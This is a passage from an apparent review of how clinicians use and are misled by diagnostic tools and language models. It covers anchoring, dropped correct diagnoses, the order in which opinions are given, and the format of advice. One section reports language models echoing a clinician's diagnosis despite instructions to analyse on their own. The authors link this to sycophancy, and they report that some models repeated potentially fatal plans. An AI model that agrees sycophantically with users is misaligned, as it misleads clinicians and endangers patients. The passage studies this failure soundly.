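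When Ada's first suggestion was wrong, 46 of the 110 students' lists had the same wrong disease first, 36 had the correct one, and 28 had another wrong diagnosis. Some of the 46 matches would have occurred without Ada, but coincidence can't explain much of the agreement with three of its suggestions. Ada put pneumonia first for nine students in the granulomatosis case, and five adopted the suggestion. Six of 19 did so when it put Felty syndrome first in the arthritis case, and six of 16 when it put fibromyalgia first in the lupus case. That is 17 of 44 students (39%), whereas none of the 51 students without Ada put any of these diseases first in the same cases. Felty syndrome is a complication of rheumatoid arthritis, so the six students who chose it were close to the correct diagnosis.

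Ada's lists contained the correct diagnosis below a wrong first entry 24 times in the arthritis case, 24 times in the lupus case and seven times in the granulomatosis case. Students mostly put rheumatoid arthritis first anyway, but nearly all the unaided students did too, because they knew the disease and hardly needed a list. Fewer students recognised lupus, and although it appeared on about half of Ada's lists, this did not increase the number of students who thought of it. The probabilities beside the suggestions were little help in finding a correct entry lower down. Correct suggestions had a clearly higher average probability than incorrect ones only in first place in the granulomatosis case, and they often had a lower one.

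### Correct suggestions that clinicians left unused

The students wrote only one list each, so Knitza and colleagues could not tell which students had changed their minds. The AMIE trial, *Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models*, recorded clinicians' lists before and after they used the tool. Twenty clinicians worked on 302 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Two clinicians read each case, one using AMIE and the other using internet search and other standard references.

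| Share of lists with the correct diagnosis | First | In the first ten |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians before assistance | 15.9% | 33.6% |
| Clinicians after using search | 24.3% | 44.5% |
| Clinicians after using AMIE | 25.2% | 51.8% |
| AMIE alone | 29.2% | 59.1% |

AMIE's own lists contained the correct diagnosis in 177 cases, and the lists of clinicians who had its help contained it in about 156. So in at least about 21 cases, AMIE could produce the correct diagnosis but the clinician's final list lacked it. The true number is probably higher, because clinicians must sometimes have found diagnoses that AMIE missed. If AMIE missed the diagnosis in 15 of the 156 cases, for example, the number would be 36.

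List length doesn't explain the shortfall. The clinicians typically listed eight diagnoses after using AMIE, while AMIE listed ten. When McDuff and colleagues cut each of AMIE's lists to the length of the clinician's, AMIE's accuracy stayed at about 59%.

The shortfall is only indirect evidence that clinicians ignored correct suggestions, because they may never have seen some of them. The clinicians used AMIE through a chat window and typically asked it two short questions per case. A clinician who asked what one test result meant might not have received the full list that AMIE would produce on request. The correct diagnosis would then have gone unused because of how the clinician questioned the tool, much as the residents in Berner and colleagues' study could fail to get QMR to display a disease.

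Even when clinicians listed the correct diagnosis, they often did not rank it first. After using AMIE, they ranked it first in about 76 of the 156 lists that contained it (49%). AMIE ranked it first in 89 of 177 (50%), so the clinicians were no better than the model at moving the correct diagnosis to the top. Compared with search, AMIE raised the share of clinicians' lists that contained the correct diagnosis by about seven percentage points, but raised the share that ranked it first by only one. The order matters more if a clinician starts treatment for the leading diagnosis than if the clinician tests for every disease on the list.

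The shortfall also varied by specialty. AMIE's lists contained the correct diagnosis in 45.5% of the 33 paediatric cases, but clinicians who used AMIE listed it in only 30.3%, slightly less than the 33.3% with search. In neurology, the figures were 56.1% for AMIE alone, 51.2% for clinicians with AMIE and 36.6% for clinicians with search. The clinicians were generalists, who may find it harder to recognise a correct suggestion about a child's rare disease. But the paediatric shortfall is only about five cases, so it could be due to chance.

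The trial also supplies something that Friedman and colleagues lacked, a comparison group that took a second look without the diagnostic tool. The published figures imply these counts:

| | AMIE group | Search group |
|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnosis on the first list | 94 | 109 |
| Of these, dropped | 11 (12%) | 12 (11%) |
| Correct diagnosis not on the first list | 208 | 193 |
| Of these, gained | 73 (35%) | 37 (19%) |

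The drop rates are almost the same, and both groups spent about seven minutes revising their lists, so there is no sign that AMIE led clinicians to drop more correct diagnoses than search did. Articles and web pages can also suggest a wrong disease, so search differs from reconsidering a case unaided, and the result may not apply to QMR or Iliad. It does show that a drop rate near Friedman and colleagues' 15.3% can occur without a diagnostic program. Gains were nearly twice as frequent with AMIE as with search.

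### Leaving the correct diagnosis off the list at random

The residents using QMR, the students using Ada and the clinicians using AMIE all influenced the tool's output. Kämmer, Schauber and colleagues removed that influence by using a fixed printed list in *Differential diagnosis checklists reduce diagnostic error differentially* (2021). Ninety fourth-year medical students in Berlin diagnosed six simulated patients who were short of breath. For each patient, they watched a short video, chose from 30 diagnostic tests and gave a final diagnosis.

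One group received only these basic instructions. A second group also had to write down every diagnosis they considered and rank them. The rest followed the same instructions with a checklist of 17 possible causes of breathlessness in alphabetical order. One version of the checklist contained the correct diagnoses for only the first three patients, and the other for only the last three. The researchers randomly assigned the versions, so each correct diagnosis was on the checklist for some students and missing for others. They warned the students that the correct diagnosis might not be on the checklist.

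| Condition | Correct diagnosis on student's own list | Correct final diagnosis | Average confidence (10 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final diagnosis only | No list | 49% | 59 |
| Told to list and rank diagnoses | 69% | 53% | 65 |
| Checklist with the correct diagnosis | 89% | 75% | 73 |
| Checklist without it | 66% | 43% | 68 |

When the correct diagnosis was on the checklist, students left it off their own lists 11% of the time, compared with 31% for students who had to think of it unaided. In Harada and colleagues' trial, physicians omitted the correct diagnosis 15.9% of the time when a ranked list included it, and they had a similar advantage over colleagues without the list. After adjustment for case difficulty, a checklist with the correct diagnosis raised the students' final accuracy by 23 percentage points compared with the basic instructions (confidence interval 11 to 34). Because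 the students had no control over the checklist, these results are much stronger evidence than the QMR studies that displaying a disease helps people diagnose it.

When students used the complete checklist, 89% of their lists contained the correct diagnosis but only 75% of their final diagnoses were correct, so in at least 14% of cases a student listed the correct diagnosis and then chose another. Scoring only whether a list contains the correct disease can easily miss these errors.

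A checklist without the correct diagnosis did little measurable harm. Compared with the basic instructions, it led to an adjusted loss of 3 points, with a confidence interval from a loss of 15 to a gain of 9. Even though the checklist omitted the disease, 66% of students listed it, almost as many as in the group without a checklist.

Omitting the correct disease from the checklist may have made students less willing to choose it. Assuming that every student with a correct final diagnosis had also listed it, about 65% of the students who thought of the missing disease chose it, compared with 77% of those who thought of it without a checklist. The difference may be due to chance, but it is consistent with students treating a disease's absence from the checklist as evidence against it. That inference would have been a mistake here, because the researchers had chosen the omitted diseases at random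 and had warned the students about the gaps.

The students' confidence did not reflect whether the correct diagnosis was missing from the checklist. After adjustment, confidence was about 10 points higher with either kind of checklist than with the basic instructions, although only the complete one improved accuracy. Students with the incomplete checklist also spent the longest on each case (4 minutes 20 seconds, compared with 2 minutes 59 seconds under the basic instructions), but they did not order more tests or more relevant ones.

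With Harada and colleagues' ranked list, the gain was about 10 points when the list contained the correct diagnosis and the loss was about 8 when it didn't, so the list would have had to contain the correct diagnosis in about 44% of cases for the gains to offset the losses. For the Berlin checklist, that figure would be about 19%, based on an unadjusted gain of 26 points when the checklist was complete and a loss of 6 when it was incomplete. One possible reason for the difference is that an alphabetical checklist has no leading suggestion, so an incomplete one doesn't promote any particular wrong answer. But the two studies also differ in their participants, cases and instructions, and neither loss was estimated precisely.

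Kämmer and colleagues varied whether the correct diagnosis was on the list but not its position, so their experiment does not measure the effect of rank. They could measure it by shuffling the 17 diseases for each student. The correct one would then be near the top for some students and near the bottom for others, regardless of what they knew or how clearly the findings pointed to it. If students who saw it in sixteenth place listed it as often as those who saw it in second, a low position would not by itself explain why clinicians overlook correct suggestions. Dror and Wertheim varied the position of the matching print in this way for fingerprint examiners. Berner, Knitza, McDuff and their colleagues did not vary the position of diseases this way, so their results can't show how often a clinician would have used a correct suggestion if the tool had ranked it higher.

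## Whether the clinician or the tool gives the first opinion

Clinicians who read a ranked list before thinking about the patient may anchor on its leading suggestion. If they think first, they may anchor on their own initial idea and give too little weight to a good list. A language model can also anchor on the clinician's opinion if it receives that opinion before generating its own.

### How firmly clinicians hold a first idea

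Physicians form their first ideas about a patient within seconds. In *The Role of Physicians’ First Impressions in the Diagnosis of Possible Cancers*, Kostopoulou, Sirota and colleagues (2016) measured how well those ideas predict the final diagnosis. Ninety British family physicians held simulated consultations with patients who might have cancer but had none of its alarm symptoms. One patient, for example, had been constipated for a month, which irritable bowel syndrome could also explain. In two of the three cancer cases, the physicians thought aloud, and the researchers noted whether they mentioned cancer after reading a short introduction but before asking any questions. The physicians diagnosed cancer, as the main diagnosis or an alternative, in 67 of the 108 consultations where they had mentioned it at that point (62%) and in 26 of the 104 where they had not (25%).

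Physicians who mentioned cancer early also asked more questions about it, and those questions accounted for 29% of the link between first thoughts and final diagnoses. But the researchers did not assign first thoughts at random, and a physician who is generally alert to cancer will tend both to mention it early and to diagnose it later. The strength of the link also depends on how the researchers treat 85 other consultations in which the physician said too little to classify. The odds of a cancer diagnosis were 4.9 times as high after an early mention if those consultations are excluded, and 2.4 times as high if they are counted as having no early mention.

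*Effects of a Decision Support System on the Diagnostic Accuracy of Users* (1996) is a pilot study by Elstein, Friedman and colleagues, who also ran the Iliad and QMR trial. They asked 16 internists, residents and medical students to diagnose nine cases each, first alone and then with Iliad. Participants could list up to six diagnoses per case. In more than 70% of cases, consulting Iliad left the correct diagnosis in the same position on the participant's list.

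This figure does not measure how often participants ignored good advice, because Iliad's lists contained the correct diagnosis in only 38% of cases. The correct diagnosis also keeps the same position when a participant lists it first both times, and presumably when it is missing both times. The same caution applies to the finding in *Clinician performance and prominence of diagnoses* that residents held strongly to their initial diagnoses when they used QMR.

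### Showing a list before the clinician has an opinion

Kostopoulou, Rosen and colleagues (2014) argue in *Early diagnostic suggestions improve accuracy of GPs* that most diagnostic tools give advice too late. By the time physicians consult one, their first ideas have influenced which questions they asked, and so which findings they can enter. They may also have settled on an explanation and become less open to others. Physicians also do not always know when they need help, so they may not consult a tool that gives advice only on request.

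To test the effect of showing a list earlier, the researchers recruited 297 general practitioners (GPs) in England, who each diagnosed nine simulated patients with chest pain, abdominal pain or breathlessness. All the GPs read background information and the reason for the visit, then asked for any further information they wanted. One group worked unaided. A second group saw a list of possible diagnoses before asking anything. The third group gave a diagnosis and a plan, then saw a list of the diseases that their questions had not ruled out. They could then ask more questions or change their answer.

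The unaided GPs diagnosed 63% of cases correctly, those with the early list 69% and those with the late list 65%. The odds of a correct diagnosis were 1.31 times as high with the early list as with none (95% confidence interval 1.03 to 1.66). The odds ratio for the late list was 1.10 (0.88 to 1.37), which is compatible with no effect.

The researchers compared the early-list and late-list groups only with the unaided group, so their results do not show that early lists are better than late ones. The observed difference between early and late was four points, but judging by the published intervals, the true difference could be anywhere from about 1 point in favour of the late list to 9 points in favour of the early one.

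A repeat of the trial in Greece strengthens the case for early lists. In *Early diagnostic suggestions improve accuracy of family physicians*, Kostopoulou, Lionis and colleagues (2015) gave 150 family physicians translated versions of the same cases. The odds of a correct diagnosis were 1.67 times as high with an early list as without one, and 1.40 times as high across the two trials combined. In both countries, physicians who saw the list late rarely changed their diagnosis. That fits anchoring on a first idea, although some of them were right to keep their diagnosis.

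These trials provide little evidence about anchoring on a leading suggestion, because their lists did not have one. Kostopoulou and colleagues put the diseases in a different random order for each GP, since readers might ignore the ones at the bottom. The early list averaged 17 diseases, stayed on the screen for at least 20 seconds, and served as a reminder of what to consider.

The lists were also unusually helpful. DXplain generated them from the patient's background and main complaint, two GPs checked them, and every early list included the correct diagnosis. In each case, a more common disease could explain some of the symptoms, as a chest infection could in a patient with pulmonary embolism. GPs who thought of infection first would benefit from a reminder of embolism, but a list with infection at the top might have confirmed their mistake. The trials cannot show how much harm an early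 list does when it omits the correct diagnosis or ranks a plausible wrong one first.

The team later built the same idea into a prototype inside GPs' electronic records. *Influences of early diagnostic suggestions on clinical reasoning* describes it as a third success for early suggestions, this time in consultations with actors playing patients. The prototype listed common diseases first, then uncommon ones, then rare ones, in random order within each group. The order changed as the GP entered symptoms. Thirty-four GPs made the correct main diagnosis in 49.5% of consultations without the prototype and 58% with it. They always used the prototype in their second session, so practice may have helped, although their accuracy did not improve significantly during either session. The study did not compare this order with a random one, so it cannot show whether putting common diseases first helped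 or hindered.

It is also unclear why early lists work. In the English trial, GPs who saw an early list did not ask detectably more questions or take longer. *Influences of early diagnostic suggestions on clinical reasoning* tested whether suggestions make physicians less certain of their first idea and more willing to revise it. Its three online experiments found no clear and consistent effect. The first may have missed the benefit because its 194 physicians typed a diagnosis and rated their certainty before they saw the list. They had already committed themselves, much like the late groups in England and Greece.

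The experiments did find signs that a list can have the unwanted effect of anchoring clinicians more strongly to their own diagnosis. Physicians whose diagnosis was on the list tended to request less information, to read new information as more favourable to that diagnosis and to become more certain of it. They also changed it less often, even when the new information was ambiguous. Some extra certainty is reasonable if the tool selects diseases well, but a list of nearly every plausible disease provides little evidence for any one of them.

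In a qualitative study summarised by AHRQ PSNet, a US patient-safety website, some emergency physicians thought that lists generated at triage could reduce bias, while others thought they could introduce it.

### Early and late use of Isabel

Sibbald, Monteiro and colleagues (2021) tested the timing directly in *Should electronic differential diagnosis support be used early or late* and got a different answer. They randomly assigned 190 medical students, residents and practising physicians in Canada to use Isabel early or late. Each participant worked through 16 written cases, the eight easiest and eight hardest from the bank that Friedman and colleagues had used for Iliad and QMR.

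Every participant wrote three lists of diagnoses per case, the first after seeing only the patient's age, sex and main complaint. The early group then used Isabel and revised the list, before reading the rest of the case and revising the list again. The late group read the rest of the case before using Isabel, also revising the list after each step. The table gives the share of lists that contained the correct diagnosis.

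| List | Early group | Late group |
|---|---|---|
| First | 12% (main complaint only) | 11% (main complaint only) |
| Second | 19% (after Isabel) | 21% (after the full case) |
| Third | 25% (after the full case) | 30% (after Isabel) |

The late group finished 5 percentage points ahead (confidence interval 1 to 8). Isabel received less information in the early group, because participants could enter only the main complaint and basic details. Early use also lengthened the average list more, from 5.6 diagnoses to 8.0, compared with 5.3 to 6.2 for late use. Once the early group had read the full case, its lists shrank to 7.1 diagnoses and became more accurate, so participants were able to discard some of the suggestions.

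The trial had no group that never used Isabel, but the late group's second list is a near substitute. Its members made that list after reading the full case without help, and 21% of the lists contained the correct diagnosis. The early group's final figure was 25%, which suggests that early use added about 4 percentage points. Late use seems to have added 9, the rise from the late group's second list to its third. Both estimates may be too high, because each compares a third attempt with a second, and another look at a case could help without any tool.

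Students' final figures differed less between early and late use (24% and 26%) than those of residents (27% and 34%) or practising physicians (25% and 30%). This variation by level of experience could be due to chance.

Several differences in design could explain why late lists did so well here and so poorly in the English and Greek trials. Sibbald and colleagues gave credit for a correct diagnosis anywhere on a participant's list, so participants could add a suggestion from Isabel and still keep the diagnosis they preferred. Kostopoulou and colleagues counted only the diagnosis the GP considered most likely, so a GP had to give up one diagnosis to adopt another. A late list may help clinicians add possible diagnoses but do little to change their minds about the most likely one.

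The quality of the early list also differed. Kostopoulou and colleagues' list always contained the correct diagnosis, while Isabel generated its list from one or two symptoms and could miss it. The GPs in Kostopoulou and colleagues' study also chose which questions to ask, so an early list could guide their questions. Sibbald and colleagues gave everyone the same case description, regardless of which diagnoses they suspected.

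Even the early group in the Isabel trial wrote a list of diagnoses before seeing any suggestions. The trial therefore compares getting a second opinion earlier or later, and does not test what happens when clinicians see the tool's suggestions before forming their own opinion.

According to the published article, the researchers expected the advantage they found for late use. But in their trial registration, ISRCTN's *Reducing errors made by clinicians when making a diagnosis*, they predicted that improvements would be greatest with early use. This doesn't change the data, but the result shouldn't be given extra weight as a confirmed prediction.

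### A language model as first or second opinion

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, compared the two orders using a language model. Seventy American physicians, nearly all in internal medicine, had an hour to work through up to six written cases. The tool, a version of GPT-4 with special instructions, gave five ranked diagnoses and seven next steps. The 27 physicians in the AI-first group saw its analysis before giving their own. The 43 in the AI-second group answered using ordinary references, pasted the case and their answers into the tool, read its analysis, and then kept or revised their answers.

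Two graders scored each case for the diagnoses considered, the evidence for and against them, the final diagnosis and the next steps. The AI-first group averaged 85% and the AI-second group 82%. Before consulting the AI, the AI-second group averaged 75%, which served as the score for conventional resources. After adjustment for differences between cases and physicians, the AI-first group scored 3.0 points higher than the AI-second group (confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6). The trial was too small to reliably detect a difference of that size, so it does not show that the two orders are equally good.

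On the final diagnosis and next steps alone, the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher (1.1 to 16). These parts of the score are closest to what happens to a patient, but the evidence for the difference is weaker than the interval implies. Everett and colleagues compared the groups with a simple test that lacked the main analysis's adjustments for physician and case. They also assigned whole sessions of up to five people to a group, so participants were not assigned independently.

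If the advantage is real, it has at least two possible explanations. Everett and colleagues suggest that the model's analysis is more persuasive when physicians see it before completing their own. Since the model scored 87% alone, physicians who followed it more closely would usually have scored higher. Alternatively, the AI-first group may have received better advice, because the model produced it without a physician's answer as input. The displays also differed, since a table comparing the physician's and model's diagnoses appeared automatically in the AI-second group but was optional in the AI-first group.

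Physicians in the AI-second group answered before and after consulting the model, so the trial recorded some of the harm. The score for final diagnosis and next steps fell after consultation in 12 cases (8%) and rose in 52 (36%). Eleven of the 12 falls were one point out of four, and the other was two points. A physician could lose a point by choosing a worse test, so a lower score does not necessarily mean a dropped diagnosis. The trial also had no group that reconsidered its answers without the model, so the model may not have caused all the falls.

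Dropped diagnoses cannot be counted in the AI-first group, because its clinicians gave no answer of their own before seeing the model's. Clinicians who see the list first may still miss diagnoses they would have made alone.

### How the tool anchors on its user

Everett and colleagues had instructed the model to analyse each case independently before considering the physician's answers, but in the transcripts it seemed not to. They therefore sampled 58 cases, 29 from each group, and checked how often the model's diagnoses included all three that a physician had first proposed. In the AI-second group, where the model had seen those diagnoses, this happened in 48% of cases.

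For the AI-first group, the researchers compared the model's output with diagnoses it had never seen, from physicians in the other group. All three diagnoses matched 3% of the time. This measures coincidental agreement, so nearly all of the 48% seems to come from exposure to the physician's answer. For next steps, complete overlap was 52% with exposure and 24% without it. The sample covers only two of the six cases, and the researchers chose this analysis after the trial, but the 45-point gap between 48% and 3% is too large to dismiss as chance.

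QMR's users could influence its lists only through the findings they entered, so merely suspecting a disease did not raise its score. A language model generates its answer from all the text in the conversation, including any diagnosis the user has pasted in. Everett and colleagues also point to sycophancy, a tendency to agree with the user. Developers train models partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people may rate agreement more highly than correction.

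This can make agreement misleading. In the earlier example with independent errors, the clinician is right in 60 cases out of 100, the tool is right in 75, and a diagnosis they share is right 82% of the time. Suppose the tool now repeats the clinician's diagnosis in half of the cases and works independently in the others. If we again count every case in which both are wrong as agreement, they agree in 77.5 cases and are right in 52.5 of them, or 68%, so a clinician who is unaware of the copying will trust agreement too much. The tool also offers a correct alternative in only 15 cases instead of 30.

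Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, studied this influence in simulations with 61 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They tested eight models at various settings, 21 versions in all. Each version analysed each case on its own first, and then again after reading a clinician's reasoning. The "expert" reasoning included the correct diagnosis and sensible next steps. The misleading reasoning left out the correct diagnosis and proposed steps that an inexperienced clinician might take. The researchers again told the models to do their own analysis.

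Expert reasoning raised the share of lists that included the correct diagnosis in all 21 versions, by an average of 20.4 percentage points. Misleading reasoning lowered it by an average of 5.4 points, and the drop was statistically significant in 14 versions. Misleading reasoning also made 13 versions significantly less likely to rank the correct diagnosis first.

The losses from clinician input matter more than the gains, even though those averages make it look beneficial on balance. A model that repeats a correct diagnosis the clinician already has adds little except reassurance, and Lopez and colleagues acknowledge that part of the gain is probably this kind of repetition. The model's independent list is most valuable when the clinician lacks the correct diagnosis, which is also when the clinician's reasoning makes the list worse.

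The effect of misleading reasoning varied widely by model. GPT-4o lost 29.8 points. GPT-5 lost 10.4 points without extended reasoning, but only 1.7 to 4.4 at settings that allowed it. Gemini 3 Pro lost almost nothing. Everett and colleagues' results with GPT-4 may therefore overstate the problem in newer models, though longer reasoning did not help every model family. Some models readily changed their first answer when presented with arguments and others rarely did, but misleading arguments swayed even some of the generally resistant models.

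Models can also repeat a clinician's bad plan. Independent clinicians rated the possible harm from each misleading next step. GPT-4o repeated 77.8% of the steps that could lead to death, while Gemini 3 Pro at its high setting repeated 11.1%. Lopez and colleagues then ran each simulation 20 times and kept only the steps that a model repeated in more than half of the runs. Across all versions, this cut the repetition of potentially fatal steps from 32.1% to 5.3%. They also tested telling three models that the clinician was uncertain, which recovered the accuracy lost to misleading reasoning and preserved the benefits of expert reasoning.

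### Working in turn or side by side

*Human–AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (Huang, Ling and colleagues, 2026) gives some reason to doubt that recording a diagnosis before seeing the tool's output protects a clinician from its mistakes. The study tested PULSE, a language model that searches the medical literature and gives one main diagnosis and three alternatives. On 82 difficult endocrinology cases, PULSE's main diagnosis was right 57.3% of the time, compared with 34.6% for junior specialists working alone.

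Five junior specialists first diagnosed the cases by themselves and then revised their answers after reading PULSE's output. The researchers call this serial use. Three other junior specialists and three residents worked concurrently, with PULSE's output available from the start. The two groups had similar accuracy, with the main diagnosis right in 47.6% to 56.1% of cases for serial physicians and 45.1% to 62.2% for concurrent physicians.

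The published percentages also imply how many cases each physician got right when PULSE was right and when it was wrong.

| Arrangement | Right when PULSE was right (47 cases) | Right when PULSE was wrong (35 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Serial (5 physicians) | 37 to 43 | 0 to 3 |
| Concurrent (6 physicians) | 27 to 41 | 3 to 14 |

The concurrent physicians, who saw PULSE's answer early, made less use of its correct answers than the serial physicians did and avoided more of its errors. If seeing the answer early created a stronger anchor, they should have followed PULSE more closely. The best specialist and the best resident in the concurrent group did better than PULSE alone, but none of the serial physicians did.

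One possible reason is that a physician who returns to a finished case with PULSE's output has little else new to consider, so most changes are likely to be towards that output. Physicians can weigh the output as one source among several if they read it alongside the patient's history and test results.

The comparison is far from conclusive. It involves 11 physicians, different physicians worked in each arrangement, only one arrangement included residents, and Huang and colleagues do not report assigning anyone at random. PULSE's 35 errors may also have been on cases the serial physicians could not have solved alone. Some of these physicians did abandon correct diagnoses for PULSE's wrong ones, but the low counts in the table do not measure how often this happened.

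The serial physicians were still much readier to change their diagnoses than the late groups in England and Greece, who rarely revised theirs. Those groups saw many diseases in random order, while the endocrinologists saw one main diagnosis from a tool that was more accurate than they were. Late advice can evidently influence clinicians strongly when it gives one main diagnosis and comes from a capable tool, so having the clinician go first is not a reliable safeguard by itself.

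### What order can and cannot fix

A good procedure can keep the two opinions independent until both have been given. The clinician writes down a diagnosis before seeing the tool's list, and the tool produces its list without seeing the clinician's diagnosis. With a language model, this means using a separate conversation that contains only the case, because telling the model to ignore the physician's answer did not work in Everett and colleagues' study. Agreement is then better evidence for the diagnosis, and a record of the clinician's diagnoses before and after seeing the list shows which ones the clinician added or dropped.

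If the clinician gives the first opinion, they get no help while deciding what to ask, which is when Kostopoulou and colleagues' lists were useful. A tool could start by showing an unranked list of possible diagnoses, then wait for the clinician's diagnosis before revealing its ranking. This would give early help without favouring any diagnosis, but none of these trials tested the combination. It might also take more time. In Everett and colleagues' trial, the AI-second group spent an average of 57 seconds longer per case, though the difference could be due to chance.

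This procedure would not make the two opinions fully independent, because a model that reads the clinician's notes still depends on the questions the clinician chose to ask. A tool that interviews the patient separately might fill some gaps, but misleading symptoms could still lead both the clinician and the tool to the wrong diagnosis. Whichever opinion comes first, the clinician still has to decide which to believe when they differ.

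The studies of order also lack the most important comparison for anchoring on a ranked list. Researchers would need to show one group of clinicians a wrong leading suggestion before they form an opinion, show a second group the same suggestion afterwards, and show a third group no list. They would also need to fix the list in advance so that it could not change in response to the clinician. In Everett and colleagues' trial, the two groups differed both in when the physician saw the model's advice and in whether the model had received the physician's opinion, so the trial cannot separate a clinician's anchoring on the tool from the tool's anchoring on the clinician.

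## What makes clinicians follow a list more or less

The share of clinicians who follow a wrong suggestion ranges from a few to most, depending on the study. Part of the difference comes from the cases, but researchers have also tested the effects of how the tool presents its advice, how experienced the clinician is, how much time there is, how often the advice has been right before, and whether anything prompts the clinician to doubt it. The main experiments on presentation and on prompting doubt used ranked lists. Most of the evidence on experience, time and past accuracy comes from tools that give a single suggestion or number. That evidence may not apply to lists, because a clinician who rejects the first of five entries can still choose from the other four, while one who rejects a single suggestion has to think of an alternative.

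### One diagnosis, five diagnoses or step-by-step reasoning

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to four groups. All diagnosed the same 20 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, each with a short description and one or two scans, and answered in free text. A control group of 24 received no advice. The others saw GPT-4's advice in one of three formats: a single diagnosis with little explanation, five diagnoses from most to least likely with a short justification for each, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

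In the table, following the advice means giving the model's only or first diagnosis. A range means the rate depended on whether the model's explanation was sound.

| Format | Radiologists | Model's only or first diagnosis correct | Radiologists' accuracy compared with control (95% confidence interval) | Followed correct advice | Followed wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single diagnosis | 24 | 15 of 20 | +5.0 points (−1.8 to 11.8) | 81–90% | 25–31% |
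| Five ranked diagnoses | 30 | 13 of 20 | +2.5 points (−4.0 to 9.0) | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 23 | 16 of 20 | +12.2 points (5.3 to 19.2) | 91–94% | 30% |

Radiologists who saw the ranked list followed wrong advice at least twice as often as those who saw either of the other formats. Only the step-by-step group was clearly more accurate than the control group.

The gap in following wrong advice is large, but the format may not explain all of it. GPT-4 produced each format separately and made different mistakes in each. The rates for wrong advice come from seven cases with the list, five with the single diagnosis and four with step-by-step reasoning, and some wrong answers are more tempting than others. One patient had a melanoma of the eye that had spread to the liver and bones. The list put metastatic carcinoma first and did not include melanoma, while the step-by-step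 version named it. Many radiologists might have written something like "metastatic cancer" without help.

The control group's answers could show how much of this was coincidental agreement. Spitzer and colleagues published their data but did not report that comparison. Step-by-step reasoning still did better than the list after they adjusted for whether the model was right, but that adjustment treats all wrong suggestions as equally tempting.

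Another comparison covered only the cases where all three formats were equally right or wrong. Accuracy was 77.6% in the control group, 89.6% with a single diagnosis, 95.8% with the list and 94.0% with step-by-step reasoning. The percentages imply eight such cases, and accuracy with advice was so high that the advice must have been correct in all of them. The list was therefore as useful as step-by-step reasoning when both were right, but the comparison can't show which format better protects readers from a wrong answer.

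### Does a list narrow attention?

Spitzer and colleagues suggest that people who see five named diagnoses stop looking for others. LMU University Hospital similarly states in *Medical diagnoses* (2026) that a list can seem to cover every possibility. The idea comes from research on fault trees, which are branching diagrams of the ways something can go wrong. This research suggests that a diagram with more branches looks more complete and makes people less likely to think of the missing ones.

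The experiment did not test this explanation, and the results don't fit it well. Narrowed attention would keep radiologists within the five entries, but it would not lead them to the first one in particular. In three of the seven cases where the first entry was wrong, the correct diagnosis was second, so a radiologist who never looked beyond the list could still have found it.

A simpler explanation is that the list included reasons to prefer its first entry. The published example calls metastatic carcinoma the best fit and gives a reason why each of the other four diseases is less likely. If the other lists followed this pattern, then in those three cases the radiologists read an argument against the correct diagnosis. They may have deferred to the model's comparison rather than forgotten about other diseases. Spitzer and colleagues describe the list format as including a justification for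 every entry, although they also say that the lists gave no explicit reasoning for each option. The lists were slightly longer than the step-by-step texts, averaging 209 words compared with 189.

In Kämmer and colleagues' checklist experiment, students thought of a disease missing from their checklist almost as often as students who had no checklist. This also counts against the idea that lists narrow attention, at least for lists that don't favour one diagnosis.

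Attention seems to narrow when people read images with AI. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a study in which radiologists' median sensitivity, the share of cancers they caught, fell from 71% to 39% when the AI had missed the cancer. Eye tracking showed they also spent less time looking at those cases. This is only indirect evidence that lists narrow attention, because an AI that marks part of an image directs the eye in a way that a list of disease names does not. To test the effect of lists, researchers could give clinicians cases where the correct diagnosis is missing from the list and count how many name any unlisted disease, with and without the list in view.

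### Persuasive reasons

Radiologists who saw the model's step-by-step reasoning followed its wrong advice about as often (30%) as those who saw a single diagnosis with little explanation (25–31%), although Spitzer and colleagues credit step-by-step reasoning with helping radiologists catch the model's errors. Step-by-step reasoning probably did better because the model was right in one more case in that condition and radiologists were at least as willing to follow its correct advice.

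Clinicians can also reject a wrong suggestion and still get the diagnosis wrong. If every radiologist who rejected a wrong single diagnosis had then given the correct one, the single-diagnosis group would have been at least 8 percentage points more accurate than the list group. It was only 2.5 points more accurate, so many of them must have given a different wrong diagnosis.

Clinicians can be more likely to accept wrong advice when it comes with a better rationale. AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* reports on a study by Song and colleagues, in which ten readers diagnosed 100 chest cases with a single suggestion and rationale from a language model. With a higher-quality rationale, readers had 0.79 times the odds of rejecting a correct suggestion, but 1.71 times the odds of accepting an incorrect one. In one case, the model mistook a benign-sounding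 tumour of the lining of the lung for a sarcoma and argued well for that diagnosis, and four of five readers agreed. The writing may not have caused the whole effect, because the model may write its best rationales for suggestions that fit the case unusually well. In the study by Chanda and colleagues, physicians also gave up correct answers more often when they thought a citation supported the wrong one.

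### Experience

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, compared 27 radiologists at three levels of experience. The radiologists sorted mammograms into the categories of BI-RADS, a standard scale for breast images, with one suggested category for each image and no ranked list. The suggestions supposedly came from an AI, but the researchers had made them up, and 12 of the 40 in the main part of the experiment were wrong. RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023) gives the size of each group.

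| Radiologists | Accuracy with a correct suggestion | Accuracy with a wrong suggestion | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% | 59.9 points |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% | 56.5 points |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% | 36.8 points |

Very experienced radiologists lost less accuracy, either because they trusted the AI less or because they were better at reading mammograms without it. A simple model can separate these explanations. In this model, each radiologist copies the AI's suggestion in a fixed share of cases, whether it is right or wrong, and judges the rest independently. The mammograms with right suggestions are as difficult as those with wrong ones. The difference in accuracy between the two sets then equals the share copied, because the copied answers are all correct in the first set and all wrong in the second.

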